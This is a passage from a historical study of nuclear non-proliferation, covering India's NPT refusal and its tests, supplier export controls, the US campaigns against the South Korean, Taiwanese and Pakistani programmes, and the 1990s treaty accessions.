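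Jha (1967), in *Nuclear Security*, advised the Indian government on his return that it was unlikely to get such a guarantee. Neither superpower would accept an open-ended military and financial liability beyond what the UN Charter already required, and the Johnson administration did not want any commitment that it would have to take to the Senate. A promise to protect every country in all circumstances would also have to be weaker than a promise to protect India from China. The Soviet government had revised its draft to mention the non-proliferation treaty, and Jha doubted that Moscow would remain helpful if India refused to sign. He added that even a categorical legal promise could fail, because a reluctant guarantor can always find an excuse for delay.

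India's own policy made agreement harder. The country belonged to neither bloc, and its officials had ruled out a bilateral guarantee or foreign bases in India, which might have made a promise more believable. Jha was not especially alarmed, however. He thought that if China attacked India in the near future, both superpowers would respond with the strongest possible action, "guarantee or no guarantee".

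Frontline reports that Sarabhai, in Washington with Jha, told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that without progress on disarmament "India is reluctant to give up the option of building the bomb", though Sarabhai himself did not want to build it. By September, Deputy Prime Minister Morarji Desai had heard in Washington that a joint guarantee was impractical and that Moscow had rejected the idea, Dawn reported at the time.

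The nuclear powers finally offered Security Council Resolution 255, which the Council adopted on 19 June 1968 by ten votes to none. Under the resolution, if a state without nuclear weapons was attacked or threatened with them, the Council, and above all its nuclear-armed permanent members, would have to act immediately under the Charter. The Council also welcomed certain states' intention to help a victim that was a party to the NPT.

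India, then a member of the Council, abstained along with Pakistan, France, Brazil and Algeria. Husain (1968) had set out the objections that April in *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note to the prime minister. The offer covered only parties to the treaty, stated an intention without making a commitment, and added nothing to what the Charter already required. A veto could also block the Council. Beijing took over the Chinese seat from Taiwan in 1971, so the government India feared most gained the power to veto any help. Despite his objections, Husain advised against voting no, because India might want to use the resolution if China attacked.

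### The public case and the private file

V. C. Trivedi put India's case to the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva. He argued that proliferation includes the growth of existing arsenals as well as the creation of new ones, so a treaty that stopped only new arsenals dealt with half the problem. His remedy was for all countries to stop making material for weapons. He rejected other delegates' implication that India wanted a favour in return for giving up the bomb. "Nobody wants any compensation," he said, according to the committee's record, and he quoted a British minister who in 1956 had made the same case for a general halt. He also said that countries without the bomb could tolerate an apartheid in nuclear weapons but not in the peaceful use of the atom.

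The last point concerned peaceful nuclear explosions. In the 1960s American and Soviet engineers hoped to use nuclear charges to dig canals and harbours, and India wanted to be free to do the same. The treaty bans non-nuclear-weapon parties from making any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose, because a device built for digging could also be used as a weapon. Under Article V, the nuclear-weapon states are instead to make the benefits of peaceful explosions available to them.

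Husain's note to the prime minister is unusually frank about what Indian officials thought of their own arguments. He called the complaint about growing arsenals "purely tactical" and not very convincing, since the treaty's stated subject was the spread of weapons to more countries. He thought the demand for a firmer link with disarmament was justified. He advised saying little about inspections, because pressing for them in the nuclear-weapon states would mainly embarrass the Soviet Union. India's basic objection, he wrote, was to the ban on peaceful nuclear explosions, but he admitted that the distinction between peaceful and military devices was scientifically untenable and that only Brazil supported India on the point.

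The tactical advice was that India should propose no amendments, since this might imply that it would sign an amended treaty. It should also avoid making too much of the Chinese threat, because the nuclear powers could remove that reason for refusing by offering better assurances, and because fear of China would strengthen the demand at home for a bomb. Nine days later, Haksar (1968) drafted the final instructions for Indira Gandhi, *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty*, which followed the same line. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any stronger language other states proposed on disarmament would not go far enough, so India should vote for it and then explain that it fell short.

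These papers show that the government had first decided not to sign and was then choosing arguments to support that decision, but the arguments may still have been sincere. Haksar, Gandhi's closest adviser, wrote in the same top-secret document that signing would create a false impression of progress. He also wrote that an Indian bomb was neither necessary nor desirable.

Historians disagree about whether India's refusal to sign concealed a decision to build a bomb. *The Making of a 'Ship-to-Mouth' Nuclear Power* (2014) treats the refusal as a tacit decision to build one. The National Interest's *The Recent Declassification of India's Secret 'Long Telegram'* quotes a paper, which it attributes to Haksar, calling for a nuclear stand-off with China as soon as possible. The Wilson Center's *Waiting for the Bomb* questions where that paper came from and how much it mattered, and finds no decision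 for a full weapons programme in the wider government files from 1964 to 1970. The Wilson Center's reading fits better with later events, because India did not explode a device for another six years.

### The explosion of May 1974

Sarabhai died in December 1971. Scientists at the Atomic Energy Commission who wanted to build a device then took their case to Indira Gandhi. They also recruited the defence laboratories, because they needed help making the conventional explosives that compress the plutonium. On 18 May 1974 they set off a nuclear device underground at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. The government called it a peaceful nuclear explosion and said that India had no intention of making weapons.

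The plutonium came from a research reactor near Bombay that Canada had supplied under a 1956 agreement and that used heavy water from the United States. The agreement predated the IAEA, and no international inspectors checked the reactor. Canada relied on India's promise to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, and India maintained that a peaceful explosion did not break that promise. The Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, had written to Gandhi in 1971 that Canada did not accept this reading. She replied that there was no need to interpret the agreement in advance for a hypothetical case.

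The NPT's export rule would have stopped Canada from supplying the reactor on those terms, but the reactor was already running when the treaty came into force. After the test, Haksar, by then at the Planning Commission, refused the scientists money for another and said India could not afford "a programme of bangs".

### Which explanation fits the dates

Writers have attributed India's nuclear policy to the threat from China, the pursuit of prestige, pressure from scientists, or principled opposition to an unequal order. The dates help in choosing between these explanations, provided that India's refusal to sign the treaty in 1968 is considered separately from its nuclear explosion in 1974.

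India's slow progress after China's 1964 nuclear test suggests that fear of China did not drive its programme. American intelligence agencies estimated in 1963 that India could test within four or five years, but it took more than ten and stopped work on explosives during that time. *Perceptions and purpose of the bomb* (2021), which draws on declassified Indian files, concludes that the leaders of 1964 to 1974 gave little weight to the Chinese nuclear threat. They expected the rivalry between the superpowers to restrain China, much as Jha had suggested. The small circle that approved the 1974 test also did not ask the armed forces how they would use a bomb. Defenders of the security explanation reply that security concerns shape domestic politics too, an argument made in *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation*. That is surely true of India, where few people outside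 the nuclear establishment had called for a bomb before China's test. Security concerns explain why India wanted to keep the option of building a bomb, but not why it tested a device in 1974.

The programme's stops and starts match changes in the leadership of the Atomic Energy Commission much more closely. Work on an explosive began under Bhabha, ended under Sarabhai and resumed after his death. George Perkovich, who wrote the standard history of the programme, also considers domestic politics the most important factor. The scientists still needed the prime minister's approval, and nobody knows why Gandhi gave it. She asked no questions at the decisive meetings early in 1974 and never explained her decision. Inflation and a national railway strike had made her government unpopular, so a scientific triumph was welcome. She may also have remembered that the United States had sent an aircraft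 carrier towards the Bay of Bengal during India's war with Pakistan in 1971.

The scientists' ambitions are a weaker explanation for the refusal to sign, since Sarabhai, who opposed building a device, defended keeping the option. Any Indian government would have found signing hard to justify at home. An Indian interviewed by WGBH recalled that India believed in disarmament but not in a nuclear monopoly, least of all one that its own promise would help create, and that this made the treaty politically indefensible. Principle and prestige both favored refusal, and it is not clear from the records how much each mattered. Neither explains the timing of the explosion, because India had held the same principles and wanted the same standing since the 1950s.

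On this evidence, India refused the treaty to keep a nuclear option it was not yet using, when refusing did it little harm. A better guarantee might have weakened the case for refusal, but it probably would not have been enough to change India's decision, since Husain was already worried in 1968 that the nuclear powers might offer one.

### "Nuclear apartheid"

India carried out five more tests in May 1998 and this time declared itself a nuclear power. Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister and later foreign minister, gave the fullest defence in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Singh 1998), much of which concerns how the nuclear powers themselves behave. He argued that they keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons make them safer, and that most of them extend this protection to their allies. The American, Russian, British and French arsenals, he wrote, covered the northern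 hemisphere from Vancouver to Vladivostok, an American guarantee protected Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and China had its own bomb. Africa and southern Asia were left out, and India lay between two nuclear-armed neighbours, one of which had helped to arm the other without being penalised. Singh asked why deterrence should not work in India if it works in the West.

He also rejected the claim that the treaty was a temporary measure on the way to disarmament. Its parties had extended it indefinitely in 1995, which in his view made the division between the five and the rest permanent. India had proposed equal restraint for decades, had waited 24 years after its first test before testing again, and had broken no agreement. It would accept disarmament or equal security for everyone, but not a rule that put some nations' security above that of others.

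The main reply is that the treaty is unequal but that more bombs are not the remedy. Every new arsenal is another place where an accident, a theft or a misread warning can start a nuclear war, and it gives neighbouring states a reason to build their own. According to Graham and Shaw (1998), the judgement that more nuclear-armed states would harm international security helped to win the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995. Thomas Graham had led the American effort at that conference, which adopted the extension without a vote. Most of the parties had no nuclear weapons, and they accepted an unequal rule because they expected to be worse off if every state claimed an equal right to them. Pakistan tested its own bombs about two weeks after India did, and Singh himself called this predictable.

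Indian critics objected to the nuclear tests on the basis of India's own security and stated principles. Himal's *India doomsday clock* argues that the country was militarily more secure before the tests than it had been a decade earlier, because relations with China and other neighbours had improved. It also notes that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent", and argues that a country cannot fight nuclear privilege by acquiring it.

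Singh's complaint is a strong criticism of the five nuclear-weapon states, which had promised to negotiate on disarmament but were modernising their arsenals. It is a much weaker argument for an Indian bomb, because that also depends on deterrence being as reliable between India, Pakistan and China as Singh took it to be in the West. He supported this mainly by pointing out that Western governments believed in deterrence for themselves.

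## 1974 to 1998: supplier controls, pressure on allies and Pakistan's bomb

India's 1974 nuclear explosion depended on a Canadian reactor and American heavy water. In response, the main exporters agreed on common conditions for selling nuclear equipment, and the US Congress made foreign aid conditional on what nuclear equipment the recipients bought and built. The United States also made South Korea and Taiwan, which were under its protection, stop work that could have given them a bomb, but it tried and failed to stop Pakistan.

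### The suppliers' club

The NPT's export rule did not cover know-how, such as the plans for a plant that separates plutonium. It also did nothing to discourage the sale of such plants, as long as inspectors could visit them. A committee of exporting parties, chaired by the Swiss professor Claude Zangger, had listed the goods that required safeguards but left out technology. France, a major exporter, had refused to sign the treaty and did not belong to the committee, so the other exporters had reason to fear that it would undercut them by selling without inspection.

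The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes how India's test changed American policy. In June 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards on the heavy water had been "lousy". In August he agreed to approach Moscow and Paris, though he did not want the United States to "go charging around the world, like Don Quixote" over a danger that threatened many other countries first. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced exporters, and he chose the discreet meeting.

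West Germany would attend the suppliers' talks only if France did, and Japan was unlikely to come without France either. French diplomats did not want to join what might look like a cartel of nuclear "haves", especially one directed at countries outside the treaty. In April 1975 Kissinger promised France that the group would decide by consensus and in confidence, and that its decisions would not affect contracts already in force. A French company was then selling plutonium-separation plants to South Korea and Pakistan, and the United States had to deal with those sales separately.

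The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in London that month. Its members were Canada, France, Japan, West Germany, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. They disagreed most over how much inspectors should see of a buyer's nuclear industry. Canada wanted "full-scope" safeguards, under which a country that bought one reactor would have to open all its nuclear plants to inspection. France wanted inspection only of what a supplier had sold and of any material that came out of it. French officials argued that Canada's rule amounted to imposing the NPT on countries that had not joined it, and Kissinger would not risk losing France over the point.

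The suppliers' guidelines of November 1975 required a buyer to promise not to use its purchases for any nuclear explosive. This ruled out "peaceful" explosions, which India had claimed its agreement with Canada allowed. The buyer also had to guard the material and accept IAEA safeguards on every item on a two-page "trigger list". The list included fissile material, reactors, heavy water, equipment for enrichment and reprocessing, and the know-how to run a centrifuge plant. Suppliers agreed to show "restraint" in selling enrichment and reprocessing technology, and to consult one another about sensitive cases. The guidelines were not binding under international law, and each government applied them through its own export controls.

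The trigger list omitted dual-use goods, industrial products that can also be used in a nuclear plant. George Vest, an American official who helped found the group, told Kissinger that the guidelines could not prevent a country from developing the technology on its own.

Seven more countries joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 1976. The Carter administration called for full-scope safeguards the next year, but France and West Germany still objected, and the group stopped meeting in 1978. It resumed after the 1991 Gulf War, when inspectors found how much Iraq had bought. It then adopted full-scope safeguards and later exempted India from them. The group now has 48 members, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*.

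### Penalties in American law

Congress went further than the suppliers. Senator Stuart Symington's amendment of 1976 cut off American economic and military aid to any country that imported or exported enrichment technology without meeting conditions that included safeguards on all its nuclear plants. Senator John Glenn's amendment of 1977 applied the same penalty to any country that traded in reprocessing technology, even under inspection, and to any non-nuclear-weapon state that exploded a nuclear device. In 1994 Congress added penalties for a test, barring American banks from lending to the government concerned and requiring the United States to oppose loans to it from bodies such as the World Bank. The amendments covered only events after August 1977, so they did not apply to Israel's French-built separation plant or India's first explosion.

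The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 gave non-nuclear-weapon states two years to accept full-scope safeguards or lose the right to buy American reactors and fuel. A state that tested a device or broke its safeguards agreement would also lose that right, unless the president made an exception.

India was an early test of the act. In 1963 the United States had agreed to supply fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Bombay, and India refused to open its other nuclear plants to inspection to keep that supply. President Carter approved more shipments in 1980 anyway, partly to avoid alienating India after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Senate narrowly declined to stop him. France took over the supply in 1982, so the United States could no longer put pressure on India by threatening to withhold fuel.

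### South Korea's French plant

President Park Chung-hee of South Korea relied on American troops to deter an attack from North Korea. In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw 20,000 of the 63,000 troops there, and Park began to doubt that the rest would stay. *The United States and South Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr, 2017) cites an American report that Park told Korean journalists he had ordered scientists to build atomic bombs by 1977. According to a CIA study examined in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011), Park authorised work on a weapon design in December 1974. About fifty scientists and technicians worked on warheads within a secret programme called Project 890 but made little progress.

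The programme also needed plutonium. In April 1975 South Korea signed a contract with the French company Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles for a plutonium-separation plant. That month South Korea also ratified the NPT, because Canada had made ratification a condition of selling it a reactor. The treaty did not forbid the plant, and in September the IAEA's Board approved an agreement to inspect it.

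American officials calculated that the plant could produce 20 kg of plutonium a year if it ran without interruption, enough for about three bombs of the type dropped on Nagasaki. When a Korean official offered to let American inspectors in as well, the State Department's Myron Kratzer replied that the main concern was having a plutonium plant "physically present" in South Korea, not the quality of inspection. The plant would give the country a source of weapons-grade plutonium if it ever renounced safeguards, according to a State Department memorandum held by the National Security Archive.

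In August 1975, US Ambassador Richard Sneider asked the South Korean government to cancel the contract. Korean officials refused and asked why Washington was singling them out when Japan was buying a much larger French plant and had not ratified the NPT. Sneider answered that Japan "was not on the DMZ", the heavily armed border zone between the two Koreas.

Washington could threaten South Korea's whole nuclear power programme. South Korea had asked the US Export-Import Bank for a $132 million loan and $117 million in credit guarantees to buy a second American reactor, and Congress was treating cancellation of the French plant as a condition of the financing. The first reactor needed an American licence for its fuel. South Korea had also accepted an interpretation of an earlier agreement that gave the United States a veto over reprocessing fuel from American reactors. *Memorandum From Jan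 Lodal and David Elliott of the National Security Council* called this a "tortured interpretation". The two White House aides still doubted that pressure would work for long, because South Korea would still have its reasons for wanting a bomb.

Canada held back its own reactor sale until South Korea gave up the French plant. France told American officials that it would accept cancellation if somebody reimbursed the company's costs, about $4 million. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) shows that the French government was divided. Its atomic energy commission kept promoting the sale, while President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, who wanted American help with missiles and computers for France's own nuclear force, delayed approval. In December 1975 the French company told a Korean official about the delay. South Korea cancelled the contract the next month.

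According to Choi and Lee, South Korea resisted American pressure for months while it still expected France to deliver, rather than simply obeying its ally. But the pressure was already having an effect by October, when the Korean ambassador conceded that cancellation "might be necessary" if Washington insisted.

Park suspended Project 890 only in December 1976, after American officials had told his ministers that it endangered the alliance. Hayes and Moon think reassurance mattered as much as threats. When North Korean soldiers killed two Americans in the border zone that August, the United States sent warships and flew practice bombing runs, a stronger response than Park had expected. In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of an American division and of nuclear weapons from South Korea, and Korean researchers again looked for ways to keep the option of a bomb. The Diplomat's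 *South Korea’s First Attempt at Going Nuclear* (2023) dates the end of these efforts to 1981, when the Reagan administration promised to maintain troop levels and Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, turned nuclear research to civilian purposes.

### Repeated interventions in Taiwan

Taiwan's government began laying the groundwork for nuclear weapons in 1966, two years after China's first test. Cheung reports in *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons* that the government wanted to be able to build bombs at short notice without keeping a stockpile that the United States might discover. Canada supplied a research reactor of the same model that India had used to make its plutonium. American intelligence estimated in 1972 that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for two weapons a year.

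*U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s* (Burr, 2007) describes what followed as a series of promises and relapses. In 1973 Taiwan's foreign minister assured American visitors that his government had dropped the idea of buying a reprocessing plant. By 1976 Washington had evidence that Taiwan was secretly trying to acquire reprocessing technology. It protested, and in September Taiwan promised in writing to stop all reprocessing-related activities. Within four months the State Department learned that Taiwan's nuclear research institute was in touch with a Dutch firm about reprocessing.

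Early in 1977 an inspector, most likely from the IAEA, reported finding an exit from the research reactor's fuel pond that safeguards did not cover. Although nobody found that any fuel was missing, the Carter administration demanded that Taiwan temporarily shut down the reactor, transfer its plutonium to the United States, end all work that could lead to weapons material and accept American scrutiny of all its nuclear plants. The premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, gave in that April. In 1978 an American team found signs of secret enrichment research, and Washington protested again. Chiang complained that the United States was treating Taiwan "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate", then promised that his government would not develop nuclear weapons.

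Taiwan resumed the work in the 1980s. From 1984 Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, deputy director of the research institute, met a CIA officer every few months in safe houses around Taipei and photographed documents for him. In January 1988 the CIA took Chang and his family to the United States. Chiang, who had become president, died that month, and the Reagan administration pressed his successor, Lee Teng-hui, to close the programme. American specialists then dismantled a plant for separating plutonium and oversaw the removal of heavy water and used fuel. Taiwan also shut down the research reactor. According to Burr, Taiwan had not yet separated any plutonium at the plant.

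### Why the threats worked

South Korea and Taiwan both depended on the United States for their defence. If building a bomb had lost them American protection, they would have been less safe, at least until they had a usable arsenal. Cleary, in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, finds a similar pattern more widely: leaders are most likely to give up enrichment and reprocessing when they consider their ties with Washington vital and think the technology would endanger those ties. Both governments were also building nuclear power industries that needed foreign reactors, loans and fuel. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Choi and Lee discuss, adds that both relied on export markets that a nuclear programme could have closed to them.

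The same dependence had made them want a bomb, because each feared that its protector would leave. Threats therefore worked best alongside a credible promise to stay, and Washington could offer Taiwan only a weak one. It broke off formal relations in 1979 and let the defence treaty lapse. In 1988 it had to intervene again, and could do so because it had an informant inside the laboratory and was still Taiwan's main arms supplier.

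### Pakistan's reasons

Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, then Pakistan's foreign minister, said in 1965 that if India built a bomb, Pakistanis would eat grass or go hungry to get one of their own. In December 1971 India defeated Pakistan in a two-week war, took about 90,000 prisoners and helped East Pakistan become independent as Bangladesh. Neither the United States nor China, Pakistan's two most powerful friends, prevented this. Bhutto became president that month, and in January 1972 he gathered the country's leading scientists in Multan and asked them to build a bomb.

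Bhutto made this decision more than two years before India's 1974 test. Pakistan had just lost a conventional war to India, a much larger neighbour that had kept itself free to build a bomb by staying outside the NPT. The test did not start Pakistan's programme, but it made the work far more urgent.

Pakistan proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in South Asia that same year. From 1979 it offered to join the NPT if India did so at the same time, or to have the two countries inspect each other's nuclear plants. India declined because such arrangements would leave China's weapons untouched and because it rejected the treaty itself. Pakistan risked little by making these offers, since nobody expected India to accept. Joint accession would also have left Pakistan facing India's larger army without a bomb, the situation that had alarmed Bhutto in 1971. But as long as India refused, no one could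 test whether Pakistan meant it, and Pakistani governments could cite that refusal whenever Washington asked them to sign, much as India had cited China's bomb.

### Centrifuges from European parts

Pakistan first tried to obtain plutonium. In 1974 it contracted with the French company for a separation plant much larger than South Korea's. In 1976 Kissinger offered Bhutto attack aircraft if he would give up the plant, and Bhutto refused. Washington had more success with France, which withdrew from the contract in 1978.

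By then Pakistan had another route to a bomb, through enriched uranium. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium with gas centrifuges. A centrifuge spins uranium gas at very high speed in a cylinder. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, and the gas nearer the centre becomes richer in uranium-235. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so a plant passes it through thousands in sequence. After India's test, Khan wrote to Bhutto and offered to help. He went home in December 1975 with copies of centrifuge designs and the names of the firms that made the parts, and from 1976 he ran his own enrichment project, with its main plant at Kahuta, near Islamabad.

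The suppliers' trigger list covered complete centrifuges but left out many of their parts, and Khan's agents bought these separately. They ordered steel tubes in the Netherlands, vacuum valves in Switzerland and inverters, which control the electricity supply to the centrifuge motors, in Britain. British officials discovered the inverter orders in 1978 and 1979, according to the National Security Archive. The United States then asked other members of the group to block particular dual-use sales to Pakistan, but the formal list did not change. Each ban came after Pakistan had begun buying, and its engineers were learning to make parts themselves. Khan later sold the technology to other countries.

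China helped with the bomb itself. Khan later wrote that in 1982 it gave Pakistan a tested weapon design and 50 kg of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs. China has denied helping Pakistan build nuclear weapons, though American intelligence also concluded in the early 1980s that it had helped with the design. The NPT did not yet bind China, which joined in 1992. But in the mid-1990s a Chinese state company sold Khan's laboratory about 5,000 ring magnets for centrifuges. The Clinton administration accepted China's promise not to help unsafeguarded plants again and imposed no sanctions.

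### Afghanistan and the waivers

In April 1979 the Carter administration cut off most aid to Pakistan under the Symington Amendment because of the work at Kahuta. That December Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan, and the United States needed Pakistan as a route for weapons to the Afghan resistance. Carter offered $400 million in aid. General Mohammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, dismissed it as "peanuts". In 1981 the Reagan administration offered $3.2 billion over six years, and separately agreed to sell Pakistan forty F-16 fighters.

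The Symington Amendment allowed a president to waive its ban on aid only if he had reliable assurances that the country would not develop nuclear weapons. Reagan had no such assurances, so Congress gave him a separate power to exempt Pakistan for six years. In 1984 he warned Zia in a letter not to enrich uranium above 5 per cent, well short of weapons grade, but Pakistan exceeded that level and continued to receive aid.

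In 1985 Congress passed the Pressler Amendment, which allowed aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country did not possess a nuclear explosive device and that the aid would significantly reduce the risk of its getting one. The amendment was a compromise that let aid continue, because the president could certify that Pakistan had no bomb even if it was enriching uranium and making bomb components. Another law of 1985 penalised countries that smuggled American goods for a nuclear weapons programme. In 1987 American agents arrested Arshad Pervez, a Canadian born in Pakistan, for trying to buy special steel for centrifuges. Reagan decided that the law applied, then waived the penalty.

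Reagan and his successor, George H. W. Bush, signed the certificate every year through 1989. The last Soviet troops left Afghanistan in February 1989, and in October 1990 Bush declined to sign. Pakistan lost more than $500 million a year in aid, and the United States withheld 28 F-16s for which Pakistan had already paid a large sum. By then Pakistan had the material and components to assemble a weapon at short notice.

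It is hard to say whether earlier sanctions would have stopped the programme. The 1979 aid cut-off had not slowed the work at Kahuta, and the United States had no troops in Pakistan that it could threaten to withdraw, as it had in South Korea. But Pakistan's leaders valued American aid and aircraft, and they avoided a full test throughout the 1980s. The United States had the most to offer them while the programme was still small, and it used that influence to get Pakistan's help with the war in Afghanistan. When Bush finally applied the penalty, Pakistan had little reason to give up a capability it had already built.

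### The tests of May 1998

India tested nuclear devices on 11 and 13 May 1998. A few days later its home minister, L. K. Advani, called on Pakistan to recognise the new strategic situation and change its policy on Kashmir, which both countries claim. President Clinton telephoned Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, several times and offered to release the withheld aircraft and seek repeal of the Pressler Amendment if Pakistan did not test. Sharif feared that his government would fall if he agreed. Pakistan announced five explosions on 28 May and a sixth two days later.

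On 6 June the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1172. The Council condemned the tests, demanded that both countries hold no more, and called on them to stop developing nuclear weapons and producing material for them. It urged them to join the NPT "without delay and without conditions" and recalled that neither could be a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty. It imposed no sanctions and asked other states only to prevent exports that could help the two programmes.

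The Glenn Amendment required American penalties, and Clinton applied them to India on 13 May and to Pakistan on 30 May, each time two days after the country's first test that month. The United States ended most aid, arms sales and government credit, and opposed loans from international lenders. Japan also suspended new aid, but France and Russia declined to impose sanctions. India had a large economy and substantial foreign reserves, and its growth hardly suffered. Pakistan depended on foreign loans and came close to default.

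American farmers were among the first to object to the penalties, since Pakistan was a major buyer of their wheat. In July, less than two months after the tests, Congress exempted credits for food exports. In October it allowed the president to waive most of the other penalties for a year, and by December Clinton had eased several of them and dropped American opposition to an emergency International Monetary Fund loan for Pakistan. He wanted both governments to sign a treaty banning nuclear tests, which neither has done. He also feared that an economic collapse in a country with nuclear weapons would be worse than a weak penalty.

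On 22 September 2001, President George W. Bush waived the remaining sanctions imposed on India and Pakistan for their nuclear tests. Eleven days earlier, al-Qaeda, which was based in Afghanistan, had attacked New York and Washington, and the United States again needed Pakistan's help with a war there. Neither country had joined the NPT or given up any nuclear weapons.

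## 1989 to 1995: what brought other holdouts in

Penalties did not bring India or Pakistan into the treaty, but most of the other holdouts joined in the 1990s. South Africa joined in 1991, France and China in 1992, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which became independent in 1991 with Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory, joined in 1993 and 1994.

### South Africa's six bombs

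South Africa began studying nuclear explosives for civil engineering in 1971 and around 1977 changed the aim to deterrence. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that later oversaw the program's dismantling, describes a three-stage strategy. At first the government would neither confirm nor deny that it had a bomb. If Soviet-backed forces threatened its territory, it would secretly tell the United States or other powers about the bomb. If they still did not intervene, it would announce the bomb publicly or test one underground. The government never went beyond the first stage. It completed six simple bombs, which fire one piece of highly enriched uranium into another.

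South Africa most feared the Cuban troops in Angola, whose number eventually reached 50,000. Apartheid had also left the country with few allies and a shrinking supply of foreign arms. In 1976 the United States refused to deliver fuel for a South African research reactor that the IAEA was already inspecting, and it kept the payment until 1981. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 then blocked the supply of enriched uranium for a power station that was also to be inspected. Stumpf argues that these measures lost the United States what little influence it had. But they cannot have started the programme, because the South African government had already approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974.

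Cuba agreed in December 1988 to withdraw from Angola. F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered a study of how to dismantle the bombs and join the treaty. Earlier governments had seen no point in joining while apartheid kept the country isolated, but de Klerk was about to negotiate an end to apartheid. Critics have long suspected that he also wanted to keep the bomb from a government led by the African National Congress. That motive would also fit the timing, since the enrichment plant closed on 1 February 1990, the day before he legalised the party.

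Engineers took the bombs apart between July 1990 and the middle of 1991. South Africa acceded on 10 July 1991 and signed a safeguards agreement in September, but de Klerk did not disclose the bombs until March 1993. According to NonPro Archive's *South Africa* (2023), the government said it had by then destroyed all the components, drawings and software.

The IAEA therefore had to check whether South Africa had declared all the weapons-grade uranium it had made. An enrichment plant splits natural uranium into a small enriched stream and a large depleted one. Apart from losses, all the uranium-235 that went in should be in one of the two. At the South African plant, far more of it was in some 270 cylinders of depleted uranium than in the enriched product, and the operators had never measured the cylinders' contents accurately because depleted uranium was worth so little. If the cylinders held,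 say, 2,000 kg of uranium-235, a 2 per cent error would be 40 kg, well above the 25 kg that the IAEA counts as a significant quantity.

Inspectors spent 21 months comparing the plant's operating records with its declared output. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who described the inspection in the IAEA's bulletin, report that the Agency added nuclear weapons experts to the team after de Klerk's announcement. They stress how much the inspection depended on South African help with access to closed plants and old records. In September 1993 the IAEA accepted the declaration as complete. South Africa had invited inspectors to go anywhere at any time, "within reason", and a less willing government could have made the same reconstruction impossible.

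### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil had abstained when the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in 1968. Under military rule each developed enrichment technology without international inspection, though neither built a bomb. Civilians took over in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. In 1987 President Raúl Alfonsín of Argentina took President José Sarney of Brazil to see the enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, and Sarney showed him a Brazilian nuclear plant the next year. In 1990 Brazil's next president, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a shaft that the armed forces had dug for a nuclear test.

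In July 1991 Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspection agency, ABACC, in which each country's inspectors check the other's plants. The founding agreement also banned "peaceful" nuclear explosions. That December the two countries and ABACC signed a comprehensive safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

By the time Argentina joined the NPT, it had accepted the inspections that the treaty required. Brazil had accepted them too, but it still objected to the privileges of the nuclear-weapon states and stayed out until 1998. The two countries had been rivals for influence but had not fought each other since the 1850s. Each mainly needed to know that the other was not building a bomb, and mutual inspection could show that. Both also wanted foreign technology that suppliers were increasingly unwilling to sell without full inspection.

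### France and China

France had said in 1968 that it would not sign but would behave as if it had. China had denounced the treaty as a tool of the superpowers. Both announced in 1991 that they would join, after the Gulf War revealed Iraq's secret nuclear programme. They entered as nuclear-weapon states and kept their arsenals, but the treaty now limited what they could export and barred them from helping others get the bomb. China still told the 1995 conference that the treaty was "unbalanced in certain aspects".

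### The Soviet weapons

When the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus had 81 long-range missiles with one warhead each. Kazakhstan had about 40 bombers and 104 missiles that could carry ten warheads each. Ukraine had 176 missiles and 44 bombers, with some 1,900 strategic warheads, more than Britain, France and China had combined. It also had about 2,500 short-range warheads, which Russia had removed by May 1992. These figures come from *The Trilateral Process* (Pifer, 2011), an account by one of the American negotiators.

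Belarus never seriously contested the removal of its missiles. Kazakhstan's president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, wavered until May 1992. That month Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine all promised to join the NPT without nuclear weapons, but Ukraine's parliament later attached conditions. In November 1993 the parliament claimed ownership of the weapons and suggested that Ukraine had to eliminate only 42 per cent of the warheads.

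Control of the Ukrainian weapons was divided. Russia and Ukraine both said that a missile launch required orders from Russian headquarters and the Ukrainian president. In late 1993 American officials were surprised to learn that only Ukrainian troops were guarding the stored warheads, though Russia had removed the firing devices. *Security for Disarmament* (Budjeryn 2018) introduces Ukrainian documents showing that leaders in Kyiv worried about relying on Russia to service the warheads safely.

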